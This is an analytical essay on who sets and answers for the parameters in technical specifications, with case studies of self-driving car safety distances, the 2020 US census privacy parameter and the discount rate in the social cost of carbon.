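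Regulation 157 also describes a competent and careful human driver in numbers. In its guidance on dangerous situations, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that another car cutting in is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). The automated system should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. Anyone who finds these figures can challenge them. A road safety group could ask why a machine that can't be distracted by a phone should have to do no better than a person who needs more than a second to react, and could put that question to the national government whose delegates vote on UN vehicle rules.

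The newer UN rules moved away from fixed numbers. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft technical regulation, says the draft took about ten years to write and relies on a "safety case" rather than a single fixed measure. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on the cars after their release.

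A manufacturer could include RSS in its safety case, with its chosen parameters and its reasons for them. This might produce better parameters than a committee could, since a lorry in Norway needs a different gap from a small car in Spain. The officials who approve the vehicle can then question the reasons. Other people can do so only if they can see the safety case, which may run to thousands of pages of commercially sensitive material. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN regulations on automated driving but called them the start of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

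### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain states its standard in words and gives Parliament a role. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer with them than without. The statement will guide the minister who decides whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, invited comments from anyone and stated that respondents did not need technical expertise. The government laid it before both Houses of Parliament, and it closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising government correspondence with a parliamentary committee, gives late 2027 as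 the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

The draft has ten principles, all in ordinary language. Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards, behave predictably and take particular care around people most at risk, such as children and disabled people. The draft does not set a following distance, but the Highway Code, which every British learner driver has to study, advises drivers on faster roads to leave at least a two-second gap and to double it in the wet. At 20 metres per second, a two-second gap is 40 metres. A car using RSS with b_min = 6 would keep 36.3 metres, which satisfies its proof but is less than the Highway Code advises.

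Another principle is that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. No setting of the distance formula can express this principle, because the formula deals with two cars at one moment and the principle concerns how injuries are spread across thousands of journeys. A fleet could respond properly every time and still shift danger from drivers to cyclists. The Act's required annual report on the performance of self-driving vehicles could reveal such a shift, if the government collects the right data.

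The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that early fleets would be too small to produce statistically meaningful evidence, that collision records for some areas are unreliable, and that collision figures come too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons to avoid a number for outcomes, but they don't apply to numbers for behaviour, such as following distance, which an inspector can measure on the first day.

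How strict the standard should be is a value choice, and the government treated it as one. The Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, had offered three possibilities: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or a driver who is safer than average. They found opinion too divided to recommend one and left the decision to ministers. In a later consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39 per cent opposed it. The 2026 draft keeps the standard at "equivalent to" such a driver, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argued that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that one would add to the international rules and delay the benefits of automated cars. Because this reasoning is public, people who think machines should do better than human drivers can dispute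 it.

But most of the people who commented could not say exactly what the phrase required. Participants in six workshops for the department found it somewhat ambiguous, and thought of careful driving as a set of behaviours rather than a rate of accidents. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. Similarly, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition for lane keeping systems based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Until such a benchmark is in place, whoever writes the software will set the exact gap between two cars, and the public debate will be about the principle.

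### What "provably safe" adds

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof covers planning, the part of the software that decides how to move. They treat sensing separately, using statistics, because cameras and radar make mistakes. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* makes the bolder claim that the car "will never cause an accident". Mobileye also hopes that RSS will lead to a formal "seal of safety" for automated cars, and expects these cars to be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the human rate. A buyer who saw such a seal would probably not realize that it doesn't cover whether the car has identified a pedestrian correctly.

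A safety proof can be misused to defend choices it does not justify. Suppose residents complain that automated taxis drive too close to other cars on their road, and the company replies that the taxis are provably safe. The reply would be equally accurate with a gap of 36.3 metres or 56.5, so it gives no reason for the company's choice, yet it makes the residents sound as if they were disputing mathematics. A group worried about children near parked cars could get the same reply, but the proof would not address their concern because it assumes that a hidden child stays put.

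Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a similar pattern in the military use of general-purpose AI models. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering, including "safety case", and given them looser meanings, so officials responsible for managing risk may approve systems that show only a "veneer of safety". In established practice, they explain, a safety case shows that a system meets a risk threshold that somebody else has already set.

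They take the reason for this separation from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, while society, through its institutions, decides how much to accept. By that standard, the most questionable number in the RSS paper is its fatality target, rather than any braking rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving and call it reasonable to assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one death per billion hours. They took this figure partly from aviation, where it is the chance per hour that a wing will fall off. The target is demanding, and the public might have chosen it, but the company proposed it on the public's behalf. The UN rules raise the same issue, since a safety case must show that the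 car is free from "unreasonable" risk, and someone has to decide what that means. Khlaaf and Myers West also doubt that human performance is a suitable benchmark, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their objection also applies to the benchmark of a careful and competent driver.

Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism only partly fits RSS. The companies they criticise leave terms such as "catastrophe" undefined, whereas RSS defines every term it uses. Its inventors also named the parameters, described the tradeoff and asked regulators to decide. The criticism applies more to the advertising than to the model.

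How much a label affects people is uncertain. The Department for Transport cites a survey by DG Cities, which found that a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase support for automated vehicles, and that messages about the cars' safety features worked better than messages about human error. People in the department's workshops also accepted the careful and competent standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. Wording and explanation evidently affect what people will accept, but none of these findings is about the words "provably safe", and greater acceptance does not show that people understand a guarantee. A word like "proof", which most people know from mathematics lessons, may plausibly discourage questions more than "careful" does.

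There is still a good case for the label, because the alternatives can be worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that developers usually support their claims with miles driven. A car that kills someone once in a million hours on average has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million hours without a death, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a car is any safer than that. Demonstrating a rate a thousand times lower would take about thirty billion miles, and a software change could mean starting again. A developer can also improve its record by driving on empty roads. IEEE's working group argues in its *Working Group Materials* that formal models provide "transparency and certainty" because people can verify them.

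The evidence from driving has become stronger since 2017. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, that found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Separate research using Waymo's data found 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. These figures measure injuries, which an RSS proof does not, but they cover one operator in the places where it chose to drive. They also don't show what the cars assume about a child behind a van, so a regulator would want both crash figures and a proof.

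For the car in the example, a label that included its assumptions might read: "will not hit the vehicle in front, provided that vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s², this car responds within 1 second and can brake at 4 m/s² or more, and its sensors are correct". Engineers could test the brakes in the rain, and police could check how hard drivers really brake. Nobody can check the claim that a car is "safe" or "thoroughly tested" in this way. Older industries already attach numbers to their labels. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, under which equipment rated at level 3 may fail between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the times it has to work.

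Even the longer label wouldn't explain why the company chose 8 instead of 10. To understand that choice, a buyer or a council would need to see the rejected settings and their effects, roughly as the table above shows for five of them. A manufacturer could publish such a table for its own cars with little effort, because the formula is already in the software. The British government could require one for authorisation. The minister who reads it would then have to choose a setting, or at least explain to Parliament why the manufacturer's choice was acceptable.

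## The privacy parameter in the 2020 United States census

The US Census Bureau counts the country's population every ten years. The results decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and mapmakers use them to draw electoral districts. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's answers. The Bureau therefore protected the 2020 results with differential privacy, a method with a mathematical guarantee and a parameter, epsilon (ε), that sets how much privacy people give up for more accurate statistics. It released trial data, took comments and, in 2021, announced the final value, along with information on the effects of other settings. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method.

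### Why the Bureau alters its own statistics

From 1790 to 1840, US marshals posted census returns in town squares so that neighbours could spot mistakes. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022), a study of the dispute over the 2020 method, reports that this made many people wary of answering. From 1850 the government kept most individual records closed, but during the Second World War officials used census data to help intern Americans of Japanese ancestry.

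Publishing only totals does not keep answers secret. If one table shows a single resident over 80 on a block and another gives the average household size of residents over 80 there, the second table reveals that person's household size. In 2003 computer scientists proved that anyone with enough accurate totals can rebuild the records behind them. The Bureau tried this on its published 2010 tables and reconstructed a record for each of 308,745,538 people. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) reports that the Bureau then linked these records to a commercial database and correctly identified 52 million people, 17 per cent of the population.

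Since 1990 the Bureau had relied on "swapping", which exchanges the record of an unusual household with that of another household nearby. Publishing the settings would have weakened the protection, so the Bureau kept them secret, and outsiders could not measure how much swapping distorted the data. From a technical presentation, boyd and Sarathy infer that the Bureau swapped between 2 and 4 per cent of records in 2010. The Bureau's leaders already suspected the method was vulnerable but kept using it.

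### What epsilon means

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what the Bureau publishes. For every person and every possible result:

P(result, given her real answers) ≤ e^ε × P(result, given any other answers)

One person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the factor is 1, so the results do not depend on anybody's answers and are useless. If ε is infinite, the factor has no limit.

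The simplest way to meet the condition is to add a random whole number k to each count, choosing k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). Suppose 12 residents of a block, including a particular woman, are over 80. If she had reported an age under 80, the count would be 11. The computer publishes 10 if it draws −2 in the first case or −1 in the second, and −1 is e^ε times as likely as −2. No other published figure gives a larger ratio, because her answer changes the count by only one.

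With ε at 0.1, a published count is wrong by about ten people on average. With ε at 1, the average error is less than one person, and at 5 the count is exactly right almost 99 per cent of the time. But the Bureau publishes billions of statistics, and each uses part of a total called the privacy-loss budget. A budget of 1 shared equally among ten counts leaves 0.1 for each, so each count is wrong by about ten people on average. Whoever divides the budget therefore decides which statistics and which places get accurate figures.

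Privacy worsens as accuracy improves. Suppose a neighbour knows everyone else's answers and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the woman gave a particular answer. The table shows the most confident the published data could make him under each value of ε that the Bureau chose at different stages. From the trial data onwards, the values cover only the data on people, because housing had a separate, smaller budget.

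| Stage | ε | e^ε | His 1 per cent could become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in 2018 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Earlier trial data | 4.0 | 55 | 36% |
| Trial data, April 2021 | 10.3 | about 30,000 | 99.7% |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | about 28 million | over 99.999% |

These figures are upper bounds on the risk. The real risk may be far lower, because it depends on how the Bureau spread the noise. The Bureau also used a variant of the definition that allows very rare exceptions. The mathematics is equally sound in every row, but at 17.14 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Dwork and colleagues explain that small values of ε all give much the same guarantee, whereas two systems with the same large value can protect people very differently.

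### How the number reached 17.14

The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose the value of the privacy parameter. Its members are senior career executives, according to the Census Bureau's *Modernizing Privacy Protections for the 2020 Census* (2021). In July 2018 the Bureau had asked the public which census data they used. According to Bouk and boyd's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, the request did not mention that its purpose was to prepare for a new method. Users replied that they needed all the data. The Bureau formally announced its decision to use differential privacy that December.

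Between October 2019 and April 2021 the Bureau released five sets of trial data, made by running the 2010 records through the new system. At a workshop in December 2019, demographers and other users found errors in figures for small areas and small groups. Many of the errors came from a later step, in which the Bureau turned the noisy counts into whole, non-negative numbers of people. Suppose 100 blocks are empty, and the noise adds two people to half of them and subtracts two from the other half. If the Bureau changes every −2 to zero, the empty blocks contain 100 people, and it has to remove 100 people elsewhere to keep the state's total correct. Early versions of the system made small places look bigger in this way.

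The National Congress of American Indians and the Alaska Federation of Natives asked the Bureau to discuss the method in its formal consultations with tribes. They had good reason to worry, because an error of ten people is 10 per cent of a village of 100 but only 0.001 per cent of a city of a million. The National Congress of American Indians also asked the Bureau to keep state-level data for tribal areas exact, but the Bureau refused, according to *Noise, Numbers, and the New Normal for U.S. Census Data*.

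The Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine House seats, or to the numbers of housing units and shared residences, such as prisons and dormitories, on each block. In the 2018 test it had also kept county populations exact, though the Census Bureau (2019) said the test's settings did not bind the real census. The privacy guarantee does not cover exact counts, so choosing which counts to keep exact was as much a value choice as setting ε.

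The Census Bureau developed accuracy criteria for redistricting data after discussions with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and people who draw electoral districts. According to the Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data*, one test was whether the largest demographic group's share of an area stayed within five percentage points of the 2010 figure at least 95 per cent of the time. The Bureau had already altered the 2010 figures by swapping, its older, secret method, so the test partly measured agreement with that method.

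The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) then announced a budget increase from 4.0 to 10.3 for people and from 0.5 to 1.9 for housing, and promised trial data at both settings. Users had about a month to comment. On 8 June the committee chose 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, a total of 19.61. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021) explains that most of the last increase went to total population and to race and ethnicity, for areas of at least a few blocks.

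People who used the data saw what the parameter did to it, objected, and got the parameter changed before it took effect, which British liver patients did not manage. But they mostly pushed for a higher ε, which made the statistics more accurate and the privacy protection weaker. City planners and mapmakers know which statistics they need and have professional bodies to argue for them. People whose neighbours might learn their census answers had probably never heard of ε, and few groups spoke publicly for them. According to boyd and Sarathy, most privacy organisations stayed out of the public argument, partly because the experts they relied on could not vouch for the system.

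### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama sued the Commerce Department in 2021 over the new method and the late delivery of redistricting data. Its experts relied partly on comparisons with the published 2010 figures, and their results differed from the Bureau's internal ones. A group of privacy experts filed a brief that defended differential privacy but not the Bureau's version of it. The court ruled for the government on procedural grounds, and the case ended in September 2021 without a decision on whether the method was lawful or the privacy parameter reasonable.

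An expert witness for Alabama also used the number against the Bureau, telling reporters that the method's inventors regarded "such a high epsilon as pointless". The state objected to the noise, but its witness was complaining that there was too little of it. He could do so only because the Bureau had published ε. No witness could have made a similar complaint about the 2010 census, because the Bureau did not publish its swapping rate.

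The designers of differential privacy asked for the noisy counts from before the Bureau's clean-up step so that they could evaluate the system themselves. Some lawyers feared that a second set of figures, including negative and fractional counts, would cause confusion in redistricting. The Bureau also worried that releasing everything needed to interpret the noisy counts could reveal sensitive facts, such as the racial make-up of a particular shared residence. Without the noisy counts, the designers could not determine how much the clean-up step had distorted the data or how much privacy remained.

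### Did publishing the number make matters worse?

Supporters of the new method argue that swapping had also traded accuracy for privacy, but without the public seeing it. The Bureau's scientists expected users to welcome a method whose error they could measure. But boyd and Sarathy found that openness deepened distrust. Many users had thought the published figures were people's actual answers, and did not know that the Bureau had been altering them since 1990. When the Bureau explained this to defend its new method, users felt deceived about the old one. The Bureau published its computer code, but most users wanted to see how the figures they knew would change, and they could compare the trial data only with the swapped figures.

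Kosuke Imai's team of political scientists compared districts drawn with the trial data to districts drawn with the published 2010 data, and warned of harm to redistricting. Other researchers replied that the 2010 data were not a reliable standard of truth, a criticism that boyd and Sarathy share. The team defended its evaluation in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2022). It had a practical point, because mapmakers work with whatever data the Bureau publishes, and a change in those data affects them even if both versions are wrong. But the comparison could not show which version was closer to the truth.

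According to boyd and Sarathy, transparency strengthens trust only when people share a framework for understanding what they are shown. Their rich evidence comes from four years of fieldwork among people involved with the census, including 47 interviews, and they showed drafts to 54 of those people. The evidence is weaker on cause, because the pandemic and a fight over asking about citizenship also damaged trust in that census, and most users of census data never took part in the privacy dispute.

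Their account does not make secrecy look better. People trusted the swapped figures because they did not know about the swapping, and a critic could have exposed it at any time. But it suggests that the Bureau published the number in a form that few people could use. Dwork and colleagues found a similar problem inside companies, where theorems did not persuade coworkers but simulations with sliders did. With a slider that showed the likely error in her county's population and the chance of someone identifying a resident, a county official could have said which setting she preferred. The online calculator for liver scores did something similar for Sarah Meredith, who had been told that she would not understand the formula.

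### The ban of 2026

America First Legal, a conservative group co-founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued in Florida to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in 2030 and to make it revise the 2020 figures. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). In a second suit, four Republican state attorneys general and an anti-immigration group seek to exclude people who are in the country illegally from the figures used for redistricting. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, published a strategy in 2025 for reissuing the 2020 results without differential privacy and without noncitizens. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to add a citizenship question in 2030, and the Bureau is asking one in its 2026 test, according to Georgetown University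 Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce issued a short order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), that forbids the Census Bureau to add random noise to any statistic. The preferred method is now "coarsening" (rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories), and the Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping and artificial data, as the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms, though the 2020 results stay as published. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not answer a request for examples, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*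 (2026).

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and others in the field argue in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork 2026) that coarsening can fail at both jobs. They describe a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose North Bend's brewery employs 10 people and its bottler 4, while South Bend's brewery employs 7 and its bottler 5. The government publishes only totals that cover two firms each: 12 for South Bend, 17 for brewing, and 15 for the two publicly owned firms, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. Anyone can add 17 and 15, subtract 12 and halve the result to get the North Bend brewery's 10 employees. Each total looks safe alone, but coarsening has no parameter like ε to limit what the totals reveal together.

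In one respect the ban is more democratic than the choice of 17.14. Career officials picked that number, while a minister who answers to an elected president signed the order. The order also openly states that accurate information is the department's primary objective. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* describes the order as a legitimate kind of policy choice about acceptable risk. A later government can revoke the order.

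But voters had no chance to question the order, which took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the statistical agencies' technical judgement, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027, a year after the department ruled out the main alternatives. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects the redistricting data to lose so much detail that most mapmakers would find them unusable.

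The reasons for the ban are also disputed. Critics say the noise shifted political power, although the Bureau added none to the state totals that determine House seats. Dwork points to another motive in an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, which Vought founded. The organisation complains that even with a citizenship question, it would be "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals so long as differential privacy is used". The confidentiality law requires the Bureau to conceal that kind of personal fact. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that by October 2026 the White House budget office was also reviewing a citizenship question and a plan to class noncitizens as nonresidents, with public comments due by the 13th.

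### Companies and a public register of epsilons

Companies that use differential privacy do not have to hold consultations, or even disclose the ε they choose. Apple has used it since 2016 to learn, for example, which emoji are popular. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software on Apple's Mac computers to find its ε. Each item that a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total of up to 16 a day, so the permitted privacy loss could reach 480 in a month. A customer who knew only that Apple used differential privacy would have learned little about her own privacy, just as someone who knows only that a car is "provably safe" learns little about how closely it will follow the car ahead.

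In 2016, Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy, and found no agreed way to choose the privacy parameter. One organisation was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year, while another had set a total of 0.1 and admitted that this was "an arbitrary choice". Others copied an earlier system or tried values until the results were accurate enough for the product. Only one approach started from the protection people needed. Dwork and colleagues warn of "privacy theatre", in which a company applies differential privacy so weakly that it protects almost nobody.

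Their remedy is a public register of epsilons. For each dataset, an organisation would disclose seven things:

- the ways in which one person's information could reach others
- the unit that the method protects, such as one film or a whole viewing history
- the value of ε for each item
- how fast the privacy loss builds up over time
- the total loss allowed before the organisation retires the data
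- the variant of differential privacy
- how it made all these choices, including its assumptions and subjective decisions

The second and fourth entries would have revealed a daily privacy allowance like Apple's, which "ε = 1" alone does not show. Dwork and colleagues doubt that companies would disclose any of this voluntarily, so they recommend a law requiring disclosure. They accept that the public may not understand the entries, but expect experts to use them to expose weak systems.

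OpenDP, a community project for open-source privacy software, has put part of the plan into practice with an online register. In September 2025 NIST, the government's standards institute, proposed a voluntary register in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) argue there that such a register would let the public ask why a system lacks protections that similar systems have. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which banned the method at the Census Bureau less than nine months later.

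### A register for AI specifications

A register of parameters for AI specifications would need more than these seven entries. A small ε means the same thing in any system, but a limit of 100 MWh can't be interpreted without a definition of unserved energy. The entries proposed by Dwork and colleagues cover how an organisation chose its settings but not who chose them, although the researchers asked about this in their interviews. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy goes public* reports Dwork's view that whether to use the method is always a policy decision, not a technical one. The table shows what fuller entries might look like for the census and for the imaginary grid controller.

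| Entry | ε in the 2020 census | Yearly blackout limit on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| The number and what it limits | 17.14, for data on people | 100 MWh of unserved energy |
| What it does not cover | The counts left exact | How the cuts fall on each district |
| Who chose it | The Bureau's committee of career executives | A named official or body, with the law that empowers it |
| Rejected values and their effects | 4.0 and 10.3, with trial data | 50 and 150 MWh, with the cost and the hours without power in each district |
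| Why this value | Accuracy targets for redistricting, and users' comments | The official's reason for stopping at 100 |
| Who objected, and the reply | Tribal bodies, demographers and mapmakers | Councils, patients and suppliers |
| Who can change it, and when | The committee, until the Commerce Secretary overruled it | The regulator, at a fixed yearly review |

The second row is the hardest to fill in honestly, because a modeller who never thought about districts would leave them out of the register too. Outsiders' objections could fill that gap if the register accepted them and published them next to the number. The entry on rejected values would also have to describe effects that people recognise, such as hours without power in their own district. A specification may have thousands of parameters, so developers could use a sensitivity analysis to find those that change the outcome most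 and write full entries only for those.

A register requiring one name for each parameter, that of the person who chose it, would address the problem of many hands. Everyone who worked on the grid controller would have to agree who was responsible before it was switched on, and a parliamentary committee would know whom to call. The register would need legal force, because a voluntary one mostly attracts organisations that are content to have their numbers compared.

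## The discount rate in the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage done by emitting one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide. American governments have changed this contested estimate four times in fifteen years, whereas the Commerce Secretary overruled the Census Bureau's choice of privacy parameter once. The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than the same harm today.

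The figure matters because a 1993 executive order directs agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. Suppose a rule would cost industry $100 million and prevent a million tons of emissions. At $190 a ton, the figure the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 2023, the benefit is $190 million and the rule passes. At $7 a ton, the figure agencies used a few years earlier, the rule fails unless it has enough other benefits.

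The calculation has four steps, which the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) sets out. Economists run a model of the climate and the economy far into the future, then run it again with slightly higher emissions. They subtract one run from the other to find the extra damage in each year, then discount each year's damage and add up the results. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so much of the damage comes late, when discounting shrinks it most:

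| Discount rate | $1 million of harm in 100 years counts today as | $1 million of harm in 200 years counts today as |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226,000 | $50,900 |
| 2% | $138,000 | $19,100 |
| 3% | $52,000 | $2,700 |
| 7% | $1,150 | $1.33 |

The group's 2010 estimate was $4.70 a ton at a 5 per cent discount rate and $35.10 at 2.5 per cent, using the same models and climate science.

### What the rate is made of

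Treating a discount rate as a plain financial fact assumes that somebody invests money today and eventually gives it to the people whose homes flood, which governments do not normally do. The reasoning is that $52,000 invested today at 3 per cent grows to $1 million in 100 years, so spending more than that now to prevent $1 million of harm then seems wasteful.

Economists often build the rate from a formula that grew out of Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

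r = ρ + η × g

The last term, g, is the yearly growth in average consumption per person. It is a forecast that can later be checked against actual growth. The first term, ρ, is the pure rate of time preference, or how much less a person's well-being counts for each year later that she lives. If ρ is 1.5 per cent, well-being a century from now counts for less than a quarter of ours, however rich or poor people are by then. The middle term, η, sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people in 100 years will be about seven times as rich as we are. An extra dollar is worth about a seventh as much to them as to us if η is 1, and about a fiftieth as much if η is 2.

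Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus took opposing positions on these terms. Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, treated ρ as a moral question. He saw no reason to count people less because they are born later, except for the small chance that a catastrophe will leave nobody to harm. Nordhaus, who built DICE, one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, wanted the discount rate to match the returns that people earn and accept on investments. He argued that a government may leave later generations worse off if it invests in cutting emissions when other investments would pay more. Nordhaus's values of ρ and η in the table come from the 2007 version of DICE, with growth set at 2 per cent, a common approximation.

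| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| $1 million of harm in 100 years counts as | $249,000 | $4,700 |

A factual disagreement about future growth explains only part of this gap. If Nordhaus had used Stern's growth forecast, his rate would still have been 4.1 per cent, nearly three times Stern's. The rest comes from ρ and η, and the two men disagreed about what these terms represent. Nordhaus took them to describe how people behave, which economists can observe. But using that behaviour to decide how much to protect people who are not yet born is also a value choice.

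The interagency group was sceptical of Stern's rate, objecting that his values implied that people would save 93 per cent of their income, which nobody does. Stern replied that allowing for technical progress lowers the implied saving. He also accepted that there was a case for a higher η, which would take his rate above 2 per cent. One could also reply that how much people save for themselves is little evidence of what they owe to strangers. The group settled on rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent, and included the lowest partly in response to the ethical objections.

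EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) used Nordhaus's method. Its economists chose ρ and η so that the formula would reproduce recent interest rates on government bonds and their likely path. For a rate of 1.5 per cent over the first decade, they needed a ρ of 0.01 per cent and an η of 1.02, almost exactly the values Stern had reached by moral argument. The values matched because interest rates had fallen for decades. If rates rose again, the same method would make harm to people in 2126 count for less, although nothing about those people would have changed.

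Deriving the rate from market data also involved choices. EPA calculated the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government bonds in six ways. Depending on how it measured expected inflation, it got 1.55 to 1.98 per cent for 1991–2020 and 2.12 to 2.80 per cent for 1973–2020. Using the highest of these rates instead of the lowest would cut the present value of $1 million of harm in 100 years' time from $215,000 to $63,000. EPA gave more weight to 1991–2020 because research suggested that the economy had changed in the 1990s, but it kept 2.5 per cent as its upper rate to reflect the longer period. It also cited surveys in which the median economist favoured 2 per cent.

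EPA also applied η unevenly. It counted a dollar lost by richer people in the future as less than a dollar lost today, but it added up the damage in all regions before discounting, so a dollar lost by a poor farmer counted the same as one lost by a rich landlord in the same year. EPA explained that it discounted with a global growth rate because it knew of no peer-reviewed way to set ρ and η region by region. It acknowledged the "normative dimensions" of choosing a rate, but only after many pages on bond yields.

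### Four changes in fifteen years

Until 2008, agencies that priced emissions picked their own figures. The Department of Transportation used $33 a ton for damage worldwide and $2 for damage in the United States, and the Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20. That year a federal appeals court sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation because it left out the value of cutting emissions, which the court said was "certainly not zero". The interagency group was formed in 2009.

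| Year | Decision | Central figure per ton | Main ways to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Interagency group chooses rates of 2.5, 3 and 5% | $21 | Comments on each rule that used it and, from 2013, on the figure itself |
| 2017 | President Trump disbands the group; agencies focus on damage in the US, at 3 and 7% | $7 | Comments on each rule; lawsuits against rules |
| 2021 | President Biden revives the group and its old method | $51 | Comments, invited three months after the figure came out |
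| 2023 | EPA adopts new models and rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5% | $190 | Comments on a draft; peer review |
| 2025 | President Trump disbands the group again; agencies stop pricing emissions in nearly all cases | None | Lawsuits against rules |

The $21 is for emissions in 2010 and the other figures are for emissions in 2020, in the prices of slightly different years.

The group's estimates drew little attention until 2013, when new versions of its models raised them by about half. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that this increased public interest. The White House budget office then invited comments on the estimates. In response, the group asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, to review its methods. The review, announced in *Report Recommends New Framework for Estimating the Social Cost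 of Carbon* (2017), called for a stronger scientific basis, more transparency and a better account of uncertainty. Commenters had asked questions and an independent body had judged the answers, much as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but neither could make the government act.

The review came out nine days before Trump took office. That March he disbanded the group and told agencies to follow the budget office's general guidance from 2003. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020) reports that agencies kept the old models but counted only domestic damage and replaced the old rates with 3 and 7 per cent. At 3 per cent, leaving out damage abroad was enough to cut the estimate from $50 to $7. The choice of whose harm counts therefore mattered about as much as the choice between 5 and 2.5 per cent had in 2010. The 7 per cent rate lowered the estimate further, although in 2015 the budget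 office had called that rate inappropriate for effects that span generations.

GAO also found that no federal body was responsible for carrying out the National Academies' recommendations. It advised the budget office to name one, and the office did not comment. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds*, law professor Richard Revesz predicted that the findings would weaken the administration's position in court. In July 2020 a federal judge in California struck down a rule that had relaxed limits on methane leaks from public land, partly because the rule relied on the domestic figure.

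Republican-led states had less success when they sued over Biden's interim figure itself. Two appeals courts dismissed their claims because the states could not show that the number alone had harmed them. Courts can therefore review the parameter only after an agency has used it in a rule and someone with the money and legal standing has challenged that rule.

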